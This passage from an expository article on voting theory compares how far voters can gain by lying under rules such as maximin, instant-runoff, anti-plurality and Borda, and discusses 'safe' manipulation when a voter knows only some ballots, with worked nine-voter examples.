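| Maximin | about (m − 2)n/(m − 1) | about 889 |
| Instant-runoff voting | n − 1 | 999 |
| Anti-plurality | unlimited | unlimited |

Under anti-plurality, extra honest votes only give more last places to the voter's least-liked candidate. They never help the voter's favourite against the second choice, but a false ballot can.

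Instant-runoff voting, the most resistant rule in the comparison of coalitions, is close to the bottom of this table, and the Borda count has moved from near the bottom to the top. No anonymous rule under which every candidate can win has a better guarantee than the Borda count for all sizes of electorate. The measure requires no assumption about how votes are distributed, but it doesn't account for how rare the liar's best opportunity may be.

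Low leverage that doesn't grow with n also has a strategic advantage. Suppose every voter can either lie or bring k honest supporters. If k is at least the leverage for every possible electorate, bringing supporters is never worse than lying, whatever the other voters do. If a rule's leverage has no such limit, there may be no k that makes honest voting by everyone a stable outcome, even with three voters.

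### What a liar needs to know

Our definition of manipulation does not depend on whether the voter knows the other ballots. A voter who knows only some of them may lie and end up with a worse result. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, studies *safe* lies, which can improve the result and can never make it worse, whatever the unknown ballots contain. The paper's measure is the smallest number of other ballots a voter must know for a safe lie to be possible in some situation.

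In the nine-voter election, the last voter considers voting for b instead of c. If the voter knows only four of the other ballots, the remaining four could include enough votes for c that the lie makes c lose. If the voter instead knows the ballots of all four supporters of a and one supporter of b, then c can get at most four first places, including the voter's own, and would lose the tie-break to a. Voting for b is then safe because c cannot win, and it makes b win if the other three ballots are for b.

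Yoshimura proved that many rules can require at most half the number of voters, rounded up. The result covers anonymous rules that use only first choices, elect any candidate whom everyone puts first, and never make a winner lose when a voter switches to that candidate. For nine voters the limit is five. With an odd number of voters, one rule that reaches the limit arranges the candidates in a fixed order, such as left to right, and elects the median first choice.

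The status quo rule, which changes the winner only if all voters agree, performs far worse, even though Maus and colleagues found that it has so few manipulable profiles. Knowing one other ballot can be enough for a voter to lie safely, however many people vote. Suppose a voter ranks b first, c second and the status quo a last. If the voter learns that someone else has voted for c, b can no longer win. Voting for c now either leaves a in place, as an honest vote would, or gets c elected.
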